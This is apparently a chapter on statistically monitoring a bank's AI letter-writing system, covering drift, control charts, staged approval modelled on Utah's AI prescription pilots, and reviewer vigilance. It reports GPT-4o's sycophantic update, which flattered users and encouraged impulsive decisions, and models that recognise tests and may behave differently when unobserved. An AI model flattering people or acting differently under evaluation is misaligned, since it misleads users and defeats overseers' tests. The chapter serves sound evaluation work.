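Officers should record their own verdict before they see the critique, just as they should before seeing an AI judge's verdict. They can then check the critique's claims against the account record and decide whether to change their verdict. The bank should keep both the initial and final verdicts. A critic that looks only for faults will mostly turn acceptances into rejections, so the bank should also check how many of the unaltered letters officers reject after reading the critique.

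## Validating a model's behaviour over time

Suppose the bank validates its letter-writing system in January and finds that officers accept 70% of its replies. By July that figure may be out of date, because the model, the complaints or the officers may have changed. Statisticians call such a change drift.

### Why a validation expires

A loan model stays the same until the bank refits it, but a language model usually belongs to a supplier, which can change it at any time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, within a year of its launch. A bank that checked such a model once a year, the minimum in the OCC's 2011 guidance, could have missed most of these updates. Business customers can often stay on a particular version, but only until the supplier retires it.

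The complaints change too. If the bank raises its overdraft fee in April, complaints about the fee might grow from almost nothing to a fifth of the total. If officers accept 40% of the replies about the fee and 70% of the rest, the overall acceptance rate drops to 64%, even though the model hasn't changed since January.

Officers' standards can also change. A new head of complaints may want warmer letters, or officers who have read thousands of good drafts may become fussier about small faults. The acceptance rate then falls even though the letters are no worse.

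### Telling the causes apart

To find out which of these has happened, the bank can have its officers grade three sets of letters in July:

| | January | July | What could explain a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to a fresh random sample of complaints | 70% | 52% | Model, complaints or officers |
| New replies to the January complaints | 70% | 64% | Model or officers |
| The January letters themselves, graded again | 70% | 66% | Officers |

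The letters in the last row are an anchor set, a fixed set of graded outputs that raters grade again at intervals. The letters have not changed, so the 4-point fall comes from a change in how the officers grade. New replies to the old complaints fell by 6 points, of which 4 come from the officers and 2 from the model. Replies to fresh complaints fell by a further 12 points, which the bank can attribute to a change in what customers write about. This assumes that the three effects add up.

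Each of these figures is a difference between estimates, so its margin of error is wide. Suppose each row has 400 letters, officers change their minds about a tenth of the anchor letters, and verdicts on two replies to the same complaint have a correlation of 0.5. The margins are then about 3 points for the officers, 5 or 6 for the model and 8 for the complaints. The bank could conclude that the officers have become stricter and the complaints harder, but it would have no good evidence that the model has changed.

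An anchor set works only if officers don't recognise the letters in it. If they do, they may repeat their old verdicts, which would hide any change in their standards, so the bank should mix the January letters, unlabelled, with new ones. It should also include plenty of borderline letters, because even a stricter officer will accept an excellent one. The bank should drop any letters that a policy change has made wrong. If it shortens its appeal deadline in March, for example, officers will rightly reject January letters that give the old deadline.

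The bank can give its AI judge the same anchor letters. If the judge's pass rate on them shifts by more than usual, the supplier has probably changed the judge.

### Watching the acceptance rate every week

If the bank checked the model only every six months, customers could receive bad letters for most of that time. The bank might therefore have officers grade 100 random letters a week and plot the acceptance rate on a control chart, a tool that factories have used since the 1920s. The alarm limit is usually set three standard errors below the baseline. With a baseline of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points, so the chart would signal a problem if officers accepted 56 letters or fewer in a week.

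This limit produces a false alarm about once in nine years, but it is slow to catch real problems. If the true rate falls to 65%, the alarm sounds in only about 4% of weeks. On average the bank would wait half a year for an alarm, and at 10,000 letters a month it would send about 3,000 additional bad letters in that time.

A limit at two standard errors shortens the wait to about six weeks but causes roughly one false alarm a year. Pooling four weeks of results also helps, because the bank then has 400 verdicts, which halves the standard error and raises the alarm limit to 63%. A fall to 65% then triggers the alarm in about 22% of four-week periods. Pooling a quarter's 1,300 verdicts raises the chance of detecting that fall to about 82%, but the bank has to wait until the quarter ends, and if the fall began halfway through, the good weeks before it will dilute it.

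A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids having to choose a period. Each week the bank subtracts the number of accepted letters from 67.5, halfway between the normal rate of 70 and the rate of 65 that it wants to detect. It adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever the total becomes negative. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 20:

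| Week | Letters accepted | 67.5 minus accepted | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 63 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 68 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 61 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 65 | 2.5 | 14.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| 7 | 62 | 5.5 | 23.5 |

None of these weeks would have set off the ordinary alarm, or even the one at two standard errors. The cumulative chart raises an alarm in week 7 because six of the seven results were on the low side. It takes about eight weeks on average to detect a fall to 65%, and gives about one false alarm every ten years. The ordinary chart is still useful for detecting a sudden collapse, and the bank can run both charts on the same verdicts.

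All these figures assume that the mix of officers stays the same. If a different officer graded each week's letters, and the officers' acceptance rates had a standard deviation of 6 points as before, the ordinary alarm would sound about twice a year with nothing wrong. Using the officers' verdicts to correct a good AI judge's scores would make an estimate from 100 verdicts a week about as precise as one from 320 verdicts alone.

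An overall acceptance rate can also hide a serious failure in a small group. If 2% of complaints concern inheritances, a random sample of 100 contains about two of them. The acceptance rate for inheritance letters could fall from 70% to 20%, and the overall rate would drop by only one point. In stratified sampling, the bank draws a set number from each group, for example 20 inheritance letters and 80 others. Officers would normally accept about 14 of the 20, and an alarm triggered by seven or fewer acceptances would have a 97% chance of catching that fall in its first week. To estimate the overall rate, the bank weights each group by its share of all complaints. The standard error of that estimate is 5.0 points, compared with 4.6 for a simple random sample.

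### Faults that the developers' tests missed

OpenAI and Anthropic test their models far more heavily than a bank could, yet both have described failures that their tests missed.

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, the results of automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some experienced staff who tried it thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test specifically tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call", and began to withdraw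 the update three days after completing the release.

Both sides of that decision involved human judgement. Users had judged whether they liked a reply, while staff had considered whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post that reproduces part of OpenAI's first explanation, attributes the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback. A bank that relied on its customers' ratings could similarly approve a model that promises refunds too freely.

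OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on qualitative evidence, even if the A/B results look good. One failure is weak evidence that testers' impressions are reliable in general, because OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. But it is a good reason to find out what the testers noticed and write a test for it before release.

Quality can also fall when the model hasn't changed. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that one of them, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Another corrupted some of three models' output, and the third affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The symptoms differed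 between types of hardware, so users' reports did not point to a single cause.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users had noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls had kept engineers from examining many of the conversations they needed. In *Anthropic*, the programmer Willison quotes both explanations from the company's own account. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on 17 September.

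The bank would probably have missed such a fault too. If the fault affected 16% of requests and made a quarter of those replies unacceptable, the acceptance rate would fall by 4 points, and only while the fault lasted. A fixed set of test complaints might show no change if the supplier processed them on unaffected machines.

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes similar trouble that Anthropic had in 2026 with Claude Code, its programming agent. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the amount of reasoning the agent did by default. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning in some sessions. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the agent worse at coding. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early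 March, but at first it could not easily distinguish users' reports from normal variation in feedback, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problems.

Several weeks of internal testing had shown no sign that the instruction about length did any harm. When Anthropic later removed the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop with the length instruction in place. By the earlier calculation, the bank would need about 1,780 complaints to detect a 3-point difference reliably, even if both versions answered the same complaints. A bank employee who adds "keep replies under 100 words" to the system's instructions could easily do similar damage without noticing.

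Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users helped it find the faults. The bank can use such reports to decide which letters to examine next, even though the reports aren't a random sample. Anthropic has also promised to introduce risky changes gradually and to test every change to the agent's instructions on each model.

### Replaying old complaints through a new model

Before the bank switches to a new version of the model, it can run last month's complaints through that version and compare the replies with the old ones. Real complaints include a mix of subjects, typing errors and angry customers that an invented test would probably lack. OpenAI similarly compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult requests from real use and on requests from people trying to provoke harmful answers. It reported that the new model responded more safely.

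Someone still has to judge the new letters. Officers could compare the old and new models' replies to each of 400 complaints without knowing which model wrote which. If they find 300 pairs equally good, prefer the new reply in 60 and prefer the old one in 40, the new model leads by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of just under 5. The bank also has to ask graders about the right faults. Replaying old conversations through the flattering version of GPT-4o would have produced many flattering replies, but graders who checked only accuracy might have passed most of them.

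Longer conversations are harder to replay. Suppose the old model asked a customer for the date of a disputed charge, and the customer answered "3 March". If the new model asks whether the customer still has the card, the recorded answer makes no sense, and nobody knows what the customer would have written. The bank can replay each conversation up to a chosen point and grade only the next reply. It could also have another language model play the customer, but it has to check that the simulated customers behave like real ones.

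### Models that recognise a test

A credit model returns the same probability for the same application in a backtest as in live use, but a language model can detect clues that it is being tested and respond differently. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated.

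Researchers look for these signs in a model's written reasoning, so they may miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and advises readers to consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

Differences between a model's behaviour in tests and in normal use matter most when testing whether it will misbehave when it detects no monitoring. It is less obvious why a complaints system would write better letters during a test, but the bank can check. It could take 800 real complaints, replace the customer names in a random half with names such as "Test User 14", and have officers grade the replies with the names hidden. If the acceptance rates differ by more than chance would explain, the model is responding to the test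 names. Fresh samples of letters that went to customers largely avoid this problem, because the model wrote them in normal use.

### Utah's staged approval of AI prescriptions

Such samples exist only once the system is in use, so the bank has to limit the harm it could do while evidence accumulates. Utah is doing this with medical prescriptions. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne creams and gels to adults without an office visit. It can choose only from treatments approved in advance. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review, and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of them:

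1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
3. After that, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, as well as every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes on to a doctor.

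The system can move to the next stage only if it meets targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a different schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third.

Even a perfect record in the second stage would leave some doubt. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in 500 independent cases is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.6%. So 500 cases without an error rule out only rates above about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. After the first 100 patients, an error-free record rules out only rates above about 3%. Even a rate of 0.6% would mean 600 errors among 100,000 patients.

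The agreement target is also an imprecise test with so few patients. If physicians would agree with a system 92% of the time in the long run, it has an 18% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. If they would agree exactly 95% of the time, it has a 38% chance of falling short. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but anchoring may have raised that figure if they saw the recommendations before deciding.

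An earlier pilot in Utah shows that the result can depend on the reviewers. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Its physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and about 10% at random after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In the early results, physicians agreed with 91% of the system's decisions to renew, and agreement rose to 97% after a second physician's review, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* Nolla's target of 95% lies between those two figures, so the same system could miss the target after the first review and meet it after the second.

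Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. Utah has moved the company through the stages slowly. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request after about three months, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. For Nolla, the same office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows outside auditors to receive anonymised data for statistical validation and states that Utah isn't endorsing the technology.

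The bank could copy the design. An officer would approve the first 100 letters before they go out, read the next 400 within a day of sending, and then grade 100 random letters a week. The bank should also decide in advance what results would move the system back a stage.

### Whether people notice rare errors

These arrangements depend on reviewers who stay alert, and people are poor at watching for something that hardly ever happens. In experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a moving pointer for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched cluttered images for particular objects. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

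Reading a letter is a different task, but if reviewers missed 30% of errors there as well, finding no errors in 500 cases would be consistent with a true error rate as high as about 0.85%, instead of 0.6%. If they missed half, the limit would be 1.2%. An officer who approves letters all day and almost never finds a bad one may stop reading them properly, and the bank's records would then look the same as if the system had improved.

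The objection is strong against relying on an officer's approval to stop rare, dangerous letters. It is much weaker against the weekly sample, where officers reject about 30 letters in 100 and so have no reason to expect the next one to be fine. To catch the rare errors, the bank can have a program check every balance and deadline, and have officers read more of the letters in which a mistake would do the most harm. It can also keep reading sessions short and repeat the planted-error test every week. However, planting errors makes errors more common, so officers may catch a larger share than they would if the only errors were the model's own.
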